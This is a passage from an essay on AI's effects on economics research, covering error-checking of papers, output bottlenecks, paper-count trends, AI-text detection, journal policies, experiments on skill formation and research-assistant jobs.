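Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the lowest price of catching half of all errors fell about 90-fold in a year. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a journal from checking every submission, but the problem is that authors can afford the same checks.

Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors and a checker finds 90 of them. If the authors run the checker first and fix what it finds, 10 errors remain. A journal that then runs the same checker may find none of them, because they are the ones the checker missed. The papers are much better than before, but editors can learn almost nothing about the remaining errors from a clean result.

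Mixing different models, as Lopez-Lira recommends, would help. When Litvak pooled every system's reports, they covered 93 of the 100 planted errors, while the best single system caught 71, although pooling also combines the false alarms. The eleven models that Social Catalyst Lab describes had already reviewed the APE papers and audited their code, yet the later audit still reported severe errors in most of the papers. Some of those may be false alarms, and the newer checker was probably better than the models that reviewed the drafts. If so, running new checkers on old papers is worthwhile, but papers will circulate for months before anyone has a checker good enough to catch their errors.

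All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A log of the agent's regressions would help more in finding such omissions than another reviewer of the same manuscript would.

Even with good checkers, people still have to read many papers. In the example with 10% of papers flawed, someone has to read 270 papers to find the 90 bad ones. At three hours each, that takes 810 hours, or about 20 working weeks. The APE project alone produced 1,000 papers in under four months. If checkers' confidence scores reliably showed when they were likely to be wrong, people could save time by reading only the doubtful cases. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested this and found the scores still too unreliable to decide which papers a person could skip.

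## Why cheaper tasks do not automatically mean more research

AI can do some research tasks in almost no time, but a study still takes as long as the work people must do themselves, including checking the AI's output. Whether economists then produce more research depends on how much of that work remains and whether a lack of time was limiting their output.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose the childcare study takes an economist 1,000 hours, and agents take over 600 of them at no cost in time. Each study still needs the other 400 hours, so the economist can finish at most 1,000 / 400 = 2.5 studies in the time that one used to take. More generally, if a share s of research time becomes costless and the rest stays as it was, the most that output can grow is:

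new output / old output = 1 / (1 − s)

| Share of time that AI removes | Hours left per study | Studies per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 60% | 400 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 200 | 5 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | No ceiling |

Automating a task raises output most when few other tasks are left. If a study takes 1,000 hours, automating the first 100 raises output by only 11%, but automating another 100 when 800 are already automated doubles it, from 5 studies to 10 per 1,000 hours of work. A step that looked minor at the start, such as getting permission to use a data set, can end up as most of the job. Economists call a version of this Baumol's cost disease, in which activities that don't improve take up more of the total cost as others get cheaper. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* lists it among the reasons why large gains on single tasks may not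 appear in an economy's total output.

The figures in the table are upper limits. If the economist spends 150 hours checking the agents' work, a study takes 550 hours instead of 400, and output rises to 1.8 times its original level instead of 2.5 times.

### Whether ideas were the scarce input

The formula also assumes that the economist has another study worth doing. The economist Arin Dube thinks the supply of good ideas is the real limit. In *LLMs Haven't Raised NBER Working Papers Above Trend*, a March 2026 thread, Dube (2026) argued that language models can substitute for good research assistants but not for good ideas, and that economics was never short of assistants' labour. That implies even less growth than the formula allows. An economist with three good ideas a year and enough help for four papers would write only three, even if the help were free and unlimited.

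Dube's argument applies less well to papers in general than to good papers, because the supply of ideas worth pursuing depends on how much effort they take. Gans finished weaker projects once they took less effort, so easier execution can raise the number of papers even if good ideas are as rare as before.

AI also produces ideas. *New tools for research in the age of AI* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026), a set of slides for a summer 2026 meeting, puts ideation first in a list of tasks that now take dramatically less time. But a long list of candidate questions is useful only to someone who can pick the good ones, and AI papers seem to trail published ones most in the quality of their ideas. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) treats human judgement as indispensable for work such as weighing trade-offs and guessing what might explain a surprising fact, especially where data are sparse.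 If that is right, s never reaches 100%. But the paper's model assumes that judgement is indispensable, and better AI could prove this wrong.

### Paper counts up to June 2026

Dube's evidence was that neither NBER working papers nor submissions to top economics journals had risen above trend. Three months later, Goldsmith-Pinkham reached a similar view, summarised in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026): the number of economics papers had not exploded. Most counts of papers were rising long before ChatGPT, so the useful comparison is between growth rates. The table shows annual growth in new papers on arXiv, an archive where researchers post papers before peer review, and in the NBER series:

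| | 2022–2024 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics on arXiv | 14% | 19% |
| Statistics on arXiv | 9% | 14% |
| Machine learning on arXiv | 18% | 18% |
| NBER working papers | 5% | 9% |

The number of economics papers did start growing faster, at 19% a year instead of 14%. After two years, there are about 9% more papers than there would have been at the old rate. The formula gives the same increase if economists save about 8% of their research time and use all of it to write more papers. AI may not be responsible for all of that increase.

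The NBER figure is informative because only affiliated researchers can post papers there, so newcomers can't inflate it. On SSRN, a larger archive for economics and finance, annual growth rose from about 5% to about 10%, but that estimate uses only a few old snapshots of the site. Submissions to the *American Economic Review* were still below their 2018 peak in 2025.

### How much of the text is AI-written

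Economists could also be writing about as many papers as before but using AI to help write them. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) ran NBER working papers and arXiv economics papers through Pangram, a commercial detector. Almost half of the arXiv papers and roughly a quarter of the NBER papers now contain at least one 300-word passage that Pangram classifies as AI-written. Almost none did in 2022, and the share rose sharply in 2025, as AI agents arrived.

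Pangram's developers train their detector on passages that people wrote, each paired with a counterpart that a language model wrote. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's illustration, the model gets a paper's title, the section name and the first 60 words of a passage, then continues in the same style for about 550 words. The detector learns to tell the two versions apart. The developers then test it on other human writing, add the passages it got wrong to the training data, and train it again.

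They also set a cautious threshold, because wrongly accusing an author is worse than missing some AI text. According to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that has used the detector on its submissions, Pangram flags a passage only if it estimates a more than 75% chance that the text is AI-written. A 2025 test cited in *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts, depending on the model that wrote them.

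A 15,000-word paper has 50 passages of 300 words. At an error rate of one in 1,000 passages, if the errors were independent, about 5% of entirely human papers of that length would have at least one passage flagged. That is far too few to explain a quarter or a half of papers being flagged, and the results for 2022 suggest that the true error rate is even lower.

The bigger difficulty is that a single passage, 2% of a 15,000-word paper, is enough to count, so the measure treats an economist who had AI rewrite the abstract the same as one who had it write everything. The detector also can't show whether AI wrote the code or cleaned the data. AI therefore probably wrote well under half of the text, though well over half of economists may have used it somewhere in their research. Goldsmith-Pinkham discloses that Pangram provided $5,000 of free usage for the analysis. UMass Amherst's *Study Finds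 Accelerating Adoption of AI Language Models in Economics Research Papers* reports that an earlier study, which instead analyzed writing style in 25 top economics journals, also found accelerating use of language models.

### The picture in autumn 2026

By late September, Goldsmith-Pinkham was reporting substantial growth in working papers. One friend had been horrified to see 44 new NBER papers at once. The change was less dramatic in submissions to economics and finance conferences and to journals.

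NBER numbers its papers in order, so the numbers give a rough count of its output. The list for 2 February in NBER's *New This Week* (2026) runs up to number 34786, and *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026), dated 23 November, is number 36045. That is 1,259 papers in 42 weeks, or about 30 a week, so the batch of 44 was unusually large. The 11,718 papers that Wallsten studied, from the start of 2018 to October 2026, average about 25 a week. Steady growth of just over 4% a year would explain the difference, though averages over such long periods could easily hide a recent jump.

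Computer science has seen a surge in paper submissions. ICLR, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 20,000 submissions in 2026, and annual growth in submissions has reached 60%. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that economists mainly gained new tools, whereas AI researchers also gained new questions. Economists also have to present and defend their papers in seminars, which may discourage them from submitting work they barely understand.

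arXiv received 9,869 submissions across all subjects in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). That is growth of about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the next two.

A few people can account for a lot of the growth in the number of papers. *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a finance and statistics blog post, compares Polson with Daron Acemoglu, who had 15 and whom economists have long considered extremely prolific. The whole NBER series, at 30 papers a week, takes nearly seven weeks to reach 200.

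### Other reasons for modest growth

Slow growth doesn't prove that ideas are the bottleneck, because papers appear long after the research is done. In March, people replying to Dube pointed out that capable agents were only three months old. Dube accepted that it was early but objected that enthusiasts can always say the world changed three months ago. The September figures partly support the replies, because faster research should show up in working papers before journals. But the figures would look the same if many of the new papers were too weak to submit.

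Adoption also takes time. Wallsten notes that users need years to learn what a new tool can do. In a survey of American adults that Goldsmith-Pinkham cited in the Emory lecture, about 40% used generative AI for work, but only 5% of all work hours involved it. If AI doubled what people got done in those hours, their total output would rise by 5%. Economists probably use it more than the average worker, but their gains are also limited by the share of hours in which they use it.

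AI can raise the output of individual researchers by much more than it raises the total if only some of them use it. Gartenberg and colleagues cite a study, with data up to June 2024, in which researchers who adopted AI posted 36% more papers than those who did not. If a quarter of researchers adopted AI and each wrote 36% more, the total would rise by 9%. The 36% may overstate AI's effect, because ambitious researchers may both adopt AI sooner and write faster.

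Economists may also be using the saved time for something other than writing more papers. An economist could use the 600 hours saved on the childcare study to add a second country, drop weak projects earlier, or work fewer hours. The first two would improve research, while the third would benefit the economist without changing research. None of them would increase the number of papers, so we can't tell from paper counts which is happening.

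### What editors receive

The best evidence on quality comes from *Organization Science*, a management journal whose editors have access to every submission and decision. Gartenberg and colleagues found that submissions rose 42% between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025, and that papers with AI-written text accounted for nearly all of the increase. They scored the abstracts with Pangram and followed what happened to each paper. A desk rejection is one that an editor makes without consulting referees:

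| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% |

Editors handled about 32 of the most heavily AI-written papers for each resubmission they invited, compared with about 8 papers with little or no AI text. Referees read about 10 papers per invitation in the first group and 5 in the second.

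Much of the link between AI text and rejection may reflect which authors rely on AI most, rather than AI making their papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link was no longer statistically significant. Incentives also seem to matter. After ChatGPT's release, AI-written submissions rose more at 48 business schools that had responded strongly to a 2005 ranking based on publication counts than at 48 similar schools that had not. Management differs from economics in its methods and career rules, but economists also need publications to get tenure.

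### Disclosure, fees and limits

Most journals have responded by asking authors to disclose their use of AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham checked 50 leading economics journals and found that 34 had only a rule set by their publisher, which authors could easily miss, and four had no public rule. The other 12 had their own guidance, which varied. The American Economic Association asks about any AI used in drafting or editing, while the *Journal of Labor Economics* asks only about writing and substantial rewriting. Goldsmith-Pinkham does not oppose disclosure but asks what decisions it is meant to inform.

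Disclosure rules don't seem to change much. He and Bu (2026), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, studied 5,114 journals, 70% of which had adopted AI policies. The use of AI in writing grew just as fast at those journals as at the rest. Authors disclose using AI in about one in twenty NBER papers, while Pangram detects AI text in about a quarter. Gartenberg and colleagues also point out that honest disclosure doesn't reduce the number of papers someone has to read.

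Submission fees might deter authors from submitting papers that are unlikely to be accepted. *The productivity shock coming to academic publishing* (2026) puts the average fee at economics journals at $112, which is small compared with the cost of a year's work but large compared with the cost of a paper generated for $2. If a publication is worth $10,000 to its author in pay and career prospects, a $112 fee deters only papers with less than about a 1.1% chance of acceptance, and a $300 fee deters those with less than a 3% chance. The American Economic Association raised its fee for non-members from $200 to $300 around 2020, which may be one reason submissions to its main journal fell. But fees also deter good researchers with little money, and a journal that earns money from every submission has less reason to discourage bad ones.

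Other editors limit the number of papers directly. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) took effect on 4 November. It limits each person to three submissions, as author or co-author, in any twelve months, although authors can request a fourth once a year. Submissions had risen 19% in a year, and one scholar had sent in six papers in four months. The editors know of nobody in recent years who published more than three articles there within twelve months, so they expect to lose very little good work.

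arXiv's limit, in force since October, is two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Gault (2026) reports that a small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time, which delayed other people's papers by days or weeks. The archive had already begun to require that an established author endorse each newcomer. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI text they have not checked, a penalty that The Next Web describes as a "one-strike" rule with a right of appeal.

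These limits help when a few very prolific authors cause the problem. But if 1,000 authors who each used to submit one paper a year start submitting two, submissions double without anyone reaching the limit. A cap at one journal also leaves authors free to send their other papers elsewhere. Boboris calls the arXiv limit a stopgap while the archive improves its moderation, and the political science editors expect to need further measures.

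### When attention is the scarce input

The formula for the childcare economist leaves out the time spent evaluating the finished study. Suppose each paper takes 1,000 hours of the author's work and 40 hours of work by editors and referees. Since economists do both jobs, each paper takes 1,040 hours of the profession's time. If AI removes 90% of the author's work and none of the evaluation, a paper still needs 140 hours, so output can grow to at most 7.4 times its current level instead of 10 times. If AI removes all of the author's work, the remaining 40 hours still limit output to 26 times its current level, and economists spend all their research time reviewing.

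That assumes economists would be willing to referee 26 times as many papers. If the total hours they spend refereeing stay fixed, 2.5 times as many papers would leave 16 hours for each one instead of 40. Tired editors then reject some good papers and send weaker ones to referees, who have less time left for the rest. AI referees could save some of those hours, but someone would still have to decide when to trust the AI referees.

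Book publishing has much weaker limits than journals and archives, whose editors and moderators can turn papers away. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Average ratings and sales ranks got worse. More books also found a modest readership, but Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers as a whole gained only a little. Readers can give up on a dull book after ten pages, but a minister who reads a well-written paper about childcare cannot easily tell that its main result is wrong.

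## What researchers learn by doing research

An economist who has run a similar study may spot a flaw in a well-written childcare paper that a minister might miss. Economists acquire that ability largely by doing research, so each project produces a more capable researcher as well as a paper. If an AI agent does the project, the economist may get the paper without becoming a more capable researcher.

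### Skills that come from the work

Researchers learn much of their craft through routine tasks. Suppose the research assistant who assembles the childcare data sees mothers' employment in one region jump by 8 points in a year. The assistant spends an afternoon looking for a bug before finding that the survey changed its definition of "employed", and from then on distrusts sudden jumps in any data series. An AI agent might fix the problem in seconds and record it in a log that nobody reads, in which case no researcher would learn from it.

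Researchers also learn from failure. An economist whose estimated effect disappears when one region is excluded learns how fragile a significant result can be and, after a few such disappointments, which projects to abandon early. Drafting a paper makes the economist commit to a mechanism, for example that a childcare subsidy worked by making nursery places cheaper, and vague ideas often fail at this point. If somebody at a seminar asks whether a new car plant could explain the result instead, the economist will probably ask similar questions about other people's papers.

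### Which parts of writing to hand over

Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, divides scholarly writing into seven tasks. The table applies them to the childcare study:

| Task | In the childcare study | If a model does it |
|---|---|---|
| Putting settled content into sentences | Describing the survey | Often little is lost |
| Making a vague idea explicit | Stating for the first time why the subsidy should matter | The author misses practice that builds judgement |
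| Producing alternatives | Drafting rival explanations | Useful if the author can compare them |
| Revising and criticising | Finding a gap in the argument | Model and author may do better together |
| Selecting and verifying | Deciding which claims the data support | The author still has to answer for the result |
| Designing the narrative | Choosing which cause to emphasise | It changes what readers believe, so it is part of judgement |
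| Practising | Doing all of this repeatedly | The current paper doesn't show the loss |

Delegating drafting to a model lets an author test more versions of an argument. In Fourie's example, an author has 40 hours, and each version takes seven hours to draft and one to check, so the author can test five. If a model cuts drafting to one hour, the author can test 20. Even if drafting took no time, checking would limit the author to 40.

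The main risk is letting a model formulate the problem first. Fourie imagines a historian whose archive contains a document that the standard explanation can't account for. If she asks a model for a draft before stating the problem herself, she will usually get a clear version of the standard explanation. She may then spend her time improving that text, never take the document seriously, and so get less practice at judging explanations.

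Nobody has tested this on scholars, as Fourie acknowledges. The closest evidence is an experiment with 2,582 people who wrote about public questions with an AI assistant that favoured one side. Their opinions moved about 0.4 points towards that side on a five-point scale, and warning them about the bias did not measurably reduce the shift.

Fourie treats judgement as a skill that fades without use. In simplified form:

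judgement next year = (1 − δ) × judgement this year + what practice adds

Here δ is the share that fades in a year. Practice consists of formulating problems, revising, checking claims against sources and getting feedback. Authors may skip all four if they ask AI for a finished answer at the start, but they may still do all of them if they write a rough account first and then ask for help with the English.

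### More papers now, weaker checking later

Suppose two PhD students evaluate policies, and 40% of all drafts contain a serious flaw. At first, each student catches half of the flawed drafts and discards them. One student spends the first year formulating the problems and writing the main code, and finishes five drafts. The other delegates this work and finishes ten. In the second year, both delegate and finish ten.

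Suppose two students each catch 50% of flaws in their first year. If half of that ability fades each year and a year of practice adds 50 percentage points, the student who practises catches 25 + 50 = 75% of flaws in the second year, and the other catches 25%.

| | Practises in year 1 | Delegates in both years |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: sound papers released | 3 | 6 |
| Year 1: flawed papers released | 1 | 2 |
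| Year 2: sound papers released | 6 | 6 |
| Year 2: flawed papers released | 1 | 3 |
| **Total sound papers** | **9** | **12** |
| **Total flawed papers** | **2** | **5** |

The student who always delegates releases 17 papers, of which 12 are sound and 5 flawed. The student who practises releases 11, of which 9 are sound and 2 flawed. In the second year the student who delegates leads by nine papers to seven, but only because of the flaws that got through. A department that counted papers would reward the student with the worse judgement. If a flawed paper does as much harm as a sound one does good, the students tie with a net score of 7 each. If it does more harm, practice was the better choice.

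The example assumes that human checking matters. Suppose an AI checker first removes three of the four flawed drafts in the second year, and the students catch the same shares of the remaining flawed drafts as before. The difference between the students then shrinks from two flawed papers to half a paper. Practice would still be valuable if the remaining flaw were something like the car plant, which a checker that reads only the manuscript can't detect.

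### Experiments on learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, with or without a GPT-4o assistant. All then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The unassisted programmers had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

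Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 |
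| Relied on it repeatedly for debugging | 4 | 24% | 31 |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been better learners.

In a 2024 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, described in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues used tasks closer to empirical economics. They gave consultants data science problems, which 487 people completed. Those with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher on a task that involved cleaning data in Python, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 on prediction. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better than the control group at technical questions. They had also become worse at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, which suggests that people may not learn to supervise AI just by using it.

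Other results are more encouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later gain narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. Some students broke the rules during the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15. Across 14 other studies, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19.

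The two experiments' results probably differ partly because the participants had different goals. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn the topic and rewarded good scores. A research assistant with a deadline for a set of tables is in much the same position as the programmers.

The best evidence on how to use AI comes from experiments in which everyone has the same tool, but some people are randomly steered towards a particular way of using it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering people away from having AI do the work raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of these, which Fourie also discusses, involved almost 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students. Ordinary GPT-4 raised students' practice scores by 48%, but when they were later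 tested without it, they scored 17% below the control group. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later loss.

Beginners and experts may also learn different things from the same tool. Autor registered a trial of an assistant that drafts and critiques patent claims (*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*). According to Contractor and Reyes, using the assistant improved the work that senior lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior lawyers. Perhaps lawyers need to be able to tell a good claim from a bad one before they can learn much from an AI draft.

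In a trial with about 100 law students, however, those who had used AI to summarise legal materials later wrote better analyses without it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. In a reply on Leiter Reports (2026), the researchers acknowledged that this may be partly because the trial was artificial. A partner at a law firm doesn't usually hand over the sources and explain how to use AI.

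All the students then revised their memos with AI, and weak memos tended to improve while strong ones tended to get worse. Some of that would happen without AI, because a memo that gets an unusually high mark the first time will usually score closer to the average the second time.

### When a whole community relies on AI

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how AI advice affects a community's shared knowledge. People in the model need general knowledge, such as how labour surveys work, and knowledge of their own case, such as what happened in a set of subsidised regions. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge, which the community shares. When people work to learn about their own case, they also add a little to this shared knowledge, but they get no reward for doing so. When AI gives good advice about individual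 cases, people make less effort and so add less to the shared knowledge.

The stock changes as follows:

stock next period = 1 / (1 / (stock now + new knowledge) + drift)

Drift is the rate at which the world changes and makes old knowledge less useful. Suppose drift is 1/8, the stock of general knowledge is 4 and people add 4 each period. The total is then 8, which drift reduces to 1 / (1/8 + 1/8) = 4, so the stock stays the same. If AI advice halves what people add, the total is 6, which drift reduces to 1 / (1/6 + 1/8), or about 3.4, in the next period. The stock would settle near 3.1 if people kept adding 2, but they will add less because effort benefits them less when there is less general knowledge to combine it with. In the worst case the stock shrinks towards zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse.

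This worst case can occur only if effort responds very strongly to incentives. In the model, the cost of effort e is e^α / α, and the stock of shared knowledge can shrink to zero only if α is at or below about 1.25. At that value, doubling effort raises its marginal cost by only 19% (2^0.25 = 1.19), which seems low for demanding mental work. With a higher α, better advice still reduces shared knowledge but can't eliminate it.

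The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. In an extension where AI adds some but can't fully replace people, some knowledge survives. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model is identical and disappears before the next arrives, so no experienced people are left to teach beginners.

Economics also differs from the model in that universities reward economists for adding to general knowledge through publications. The model better fits knowledge that economists share without publishing it, such as a post warning others that a survey changed its definitions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell as people turned to ChatGPT. They also describe a model by Ide in which firms automate entry-level work and so interrupt the passing of unwritten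 skills from experts to novices. Ide's model more closely matches the situation of research assistants, whom economics papers now credit less often.

According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, the main model implies a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. This is a drastic remedy for a collapse that depends on such a low cost of effort.

### How AI could train better researchers

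AI can also give researchers more practice. A student who used to finish one project in two years might finish four, and so see four times as many identification strategies succeed or fail. In *Five Thoughts on Agentic Research*, Kinsella reports that OpenAI's Codex took about three hours to rebuild a model of the British economy that had taken Kinsella and colleagues 18 months. But Kinsella had learned the model by building it and could check the new version against the old code, advantages that someone starting with the Codex version would lack.

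AI can also coach people while they do the work themselves. In a trial with 968 people, participants practised empathetic communication while AI assessed and guided them, and improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). An economics student could write an identification argument and have a model question it as a referee would. Examples can also help people learn. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI learned more than those who practised without it, although forecasters had predicted the opposite.

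Another argument is that economists should practise judging work instead of writing it. Taback (2026) argues in *Generative AI Spotlights the Human Core of Data Science* that education should focus more on formulating problems, measurement and causal identification now that AI can clean data and fit models. But people learn to judge well only if they find out when they were wrong, and in research finding out can take years. Departments could speed this up by giving students papers with planted errors, as Litvak did with AI reviewers, and telling them afterwards what they missed.

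The clearest gains are for researchers who write in a second language. In Fourie's example, they take three hours to write a page of publishable English, while a native speaker takes one. A model that closed this gap would save them 60 hours on a 30-page paper, time in which they would have learned more about English than about economics. Fourie cites estimates that scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions posted up to 89% more papers after adopting AI, compared with 24% to 46% more for those with European names in English-speaking countries. Part of this difference could arise because software that detects AI text may make more mistakes with second-language writing.

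Help with language can easily turn into help with the research question. In *Generative AI Expands the Intellectual Reach of Course Based Undergraduate Research Experiences* (2026), students describe using AI to understand unfamiliar methods and attempt more ambitious projects. One group told the AI that they liked exercise and asked it for research topics. This may have been a sensible start for beginners, but it also gave the AI the task Fourie most wants authors to keep.

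### Evidence on researchers themselves

None of these experiments tested whether economists get worse at spotting a bad identification strategy after a year of working with agents. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026) describes graduate students who do empirical research as a little-studied group. The experiments on programming and mathematics do not establish a lasting loss of skill, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). Most of those experiments used chatbots, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents because people no longer have to think about what to ask.

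Fourie proposes comparing authors who receive an AI draft at the start with authors who get help only after their own attempt, then testing both groups later without AI. Recruiting enough people would be difficult. A trial would need roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size that Contractor and Reyes found after a week. If a PhD programme admits 20 students a year, researchers would have to recruit every new student at 39 programmes and persuade half of them to write their first drafts without AI.

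## Jobs and careers in economics and social science

Most academic economists start as research assistants, then become PhD students, and then assistant professors with a few years to earn tenure. Research assistants get training and a reference letter, and professors learn which of them to recommend for a PhD. PhD students run their first independent project, and universities hire new staff largely on the basis of the resulting paper. Economists with tenure can take on slow or risky questions, and they train the next research assistants. AI could therefore leave economics short of professors by doing research assistants' work, even if it could never do a professor's job.

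### Assistants in the acknowledgements

Research assistants rarely appear on a paper's byline, but authors often thank them in the acknowledgements. Wallsten used those thanks to look for signs that AI is replacing assistants. Of the NBER papers issued from 2018 until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 40% credited an assistant. Of those issued afterwards, up to October 2026, 37% did. The full set was 11,718 papers, and the size of the fall depends on the comparison:

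| Comparison | Fall in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| With 2018 and 2019 only | about 2.5 | 0.04 |
| The same, corrected for credits that authors add in later revisions | about 2 | 0.08 |
| With 2018–2022, for papers of the same field, team size and revision status | 3.3 | below 0.001 |
| The same, within each author's papers | 4.1 | below 0.001 |

Papers credited assistants most often in 2021 and 2022, perhaps because economists used more help during the pandemic, so some of the fall may be a return to normal. Papers that still thank an assistant name as many assistants as before.

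If AI had caused the fall in credits to research assistants, credits should have fallen most in the programmes where authors report using AI, but this was mostly not the case. In the asset pricing programme, the share of papers thanking an assistant was 10 percentage points lower in 2025 and 2026 than in 2018–2024, yet none of the programme's 2026 papers mentioned using AI. This is weak evidence against AI as the cause, since many authors use it without saying so.

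The exception is a small NBER series on econometrics and methods. Between 29% and 52% of its papers credited an assistant in each year from 2018 to 2025. In 2026 only 2 of 28 did, and in 8 of the 28 the authors reported using AI, mostly for drafting and coding. Wallsten found this by looking through all 20 programmes, a kind of specification search that can turn up chance results. But if the true rate were still about 40%, fewer than one in 8,000 samples of 28 papers would have two or fewer credits, so chance is an unlikely explanation even after such a search. The authors still thanked assistants in 39% of their 18 other NBER papers that year. Perhaps AI took over the programming that methods papers need, while people still did the data work on other projects.

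Acknowledgements are an imperfect measure of jobs. An assistant who spends a year on one paper is thanked once, while another who does brief tasks for three papers is thanked three times. Customs about whom to thank also vary. Papers are published well after the research is done, so if a professor decided in the summer of 2026 not to hire an assistant, the acknowledgements might not reflect it until 2027 or later.

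Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, studied a wider set of 24 working paper series. In the 23 run by institutions, the share of papers crediting an assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six. For NBER alone, the half-yearly share crediting an assistant fell from 41% in early 2022 to 32% in early 2023, recovered to 40% by early 2025, fell to 32% again in early 2026 and was back at 41% in July to October. The first fall came within months of ChatGPT's release, too soon for ChatGPT to have changed research that was mostly finished. Because the NBER share swings this much, a drop of three points is hard to interpret.

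Fourie also compared papers by the same economist. Those that disclosed AI use credited 0.55 more assistants than those that did not, a large difference given the average of 0.83. All of it came from papers that used AI for coding, data or analysis. Papers that used it only for writing credited no more assistants than usual.

This makes sense if economists run more analyses when each one takes less time. Suppose the childcare study contains 6 analyses that each take an assistant 50 hours, or 300 hours in all. If AI halves the time, the study needs 150 hours. But if the economist then adds a second country and runs 14 analyses, it needs 350. In Fourie's data, papers that disclosed AI use were about five pages longer, mostly in the appendices, where extra analyses tend to go.

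The comparison can't show that AI created the extra work for assistants, because ambitious projects may both use AI and need more work from assistants. Most of the disclosures also came from a few series.

### When a beginner costs more than they save

A professor who takes on a beginner spends time teaching them and checking their work. Fourie draws on a theory by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo in which training survives only while the beginner's work makes up for that time. Suppose an assistant needs 5 hours of a professor's week and takes over tasks that would have taken the professor 15 hours. The professor gains 10 hours. If an AI agent lets the professor do the same tasks in 3 hours, the professor loses 2 hours a week by having the assistant do them.

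A professor may still hire an assistant, out of goodwill or because the assistant and an AI agent together can do things that were not worth trying before. But much of the benefit of training goes to the university or government office that later employs the assistant, so individual professors have little reason to keep training assistants for the good of the field.

Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, applies this to the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which he ran with a staff of about 35. He thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. Under President Clinton, he had worked there in a junior role, analysing data and drafting memos and speeches. He estimates that AI could do 95% of that job if senior economists directed it. AI could not do the chair's job, which consisted mostly of meetings, testimony and briefing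 the president.

Furman thinks the mix of tasks matters more than rank. He thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, are probably safer than some senior economists at his old office. Other former officials see the situation differently. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, asked where future senior leaders would come from if the junior roles disappeared. Casey Mulligan, who built AI tools in two federal offices, said the tools had helped increase demand for economists.

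Wider data on young graduates are mixed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in unemployment among American graduates in the summer of 2026, but Fourie cites payroll and résumé studies that found less entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both findings can be true, because graduates who can't get one kind of job often take another.

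### Support and seniority

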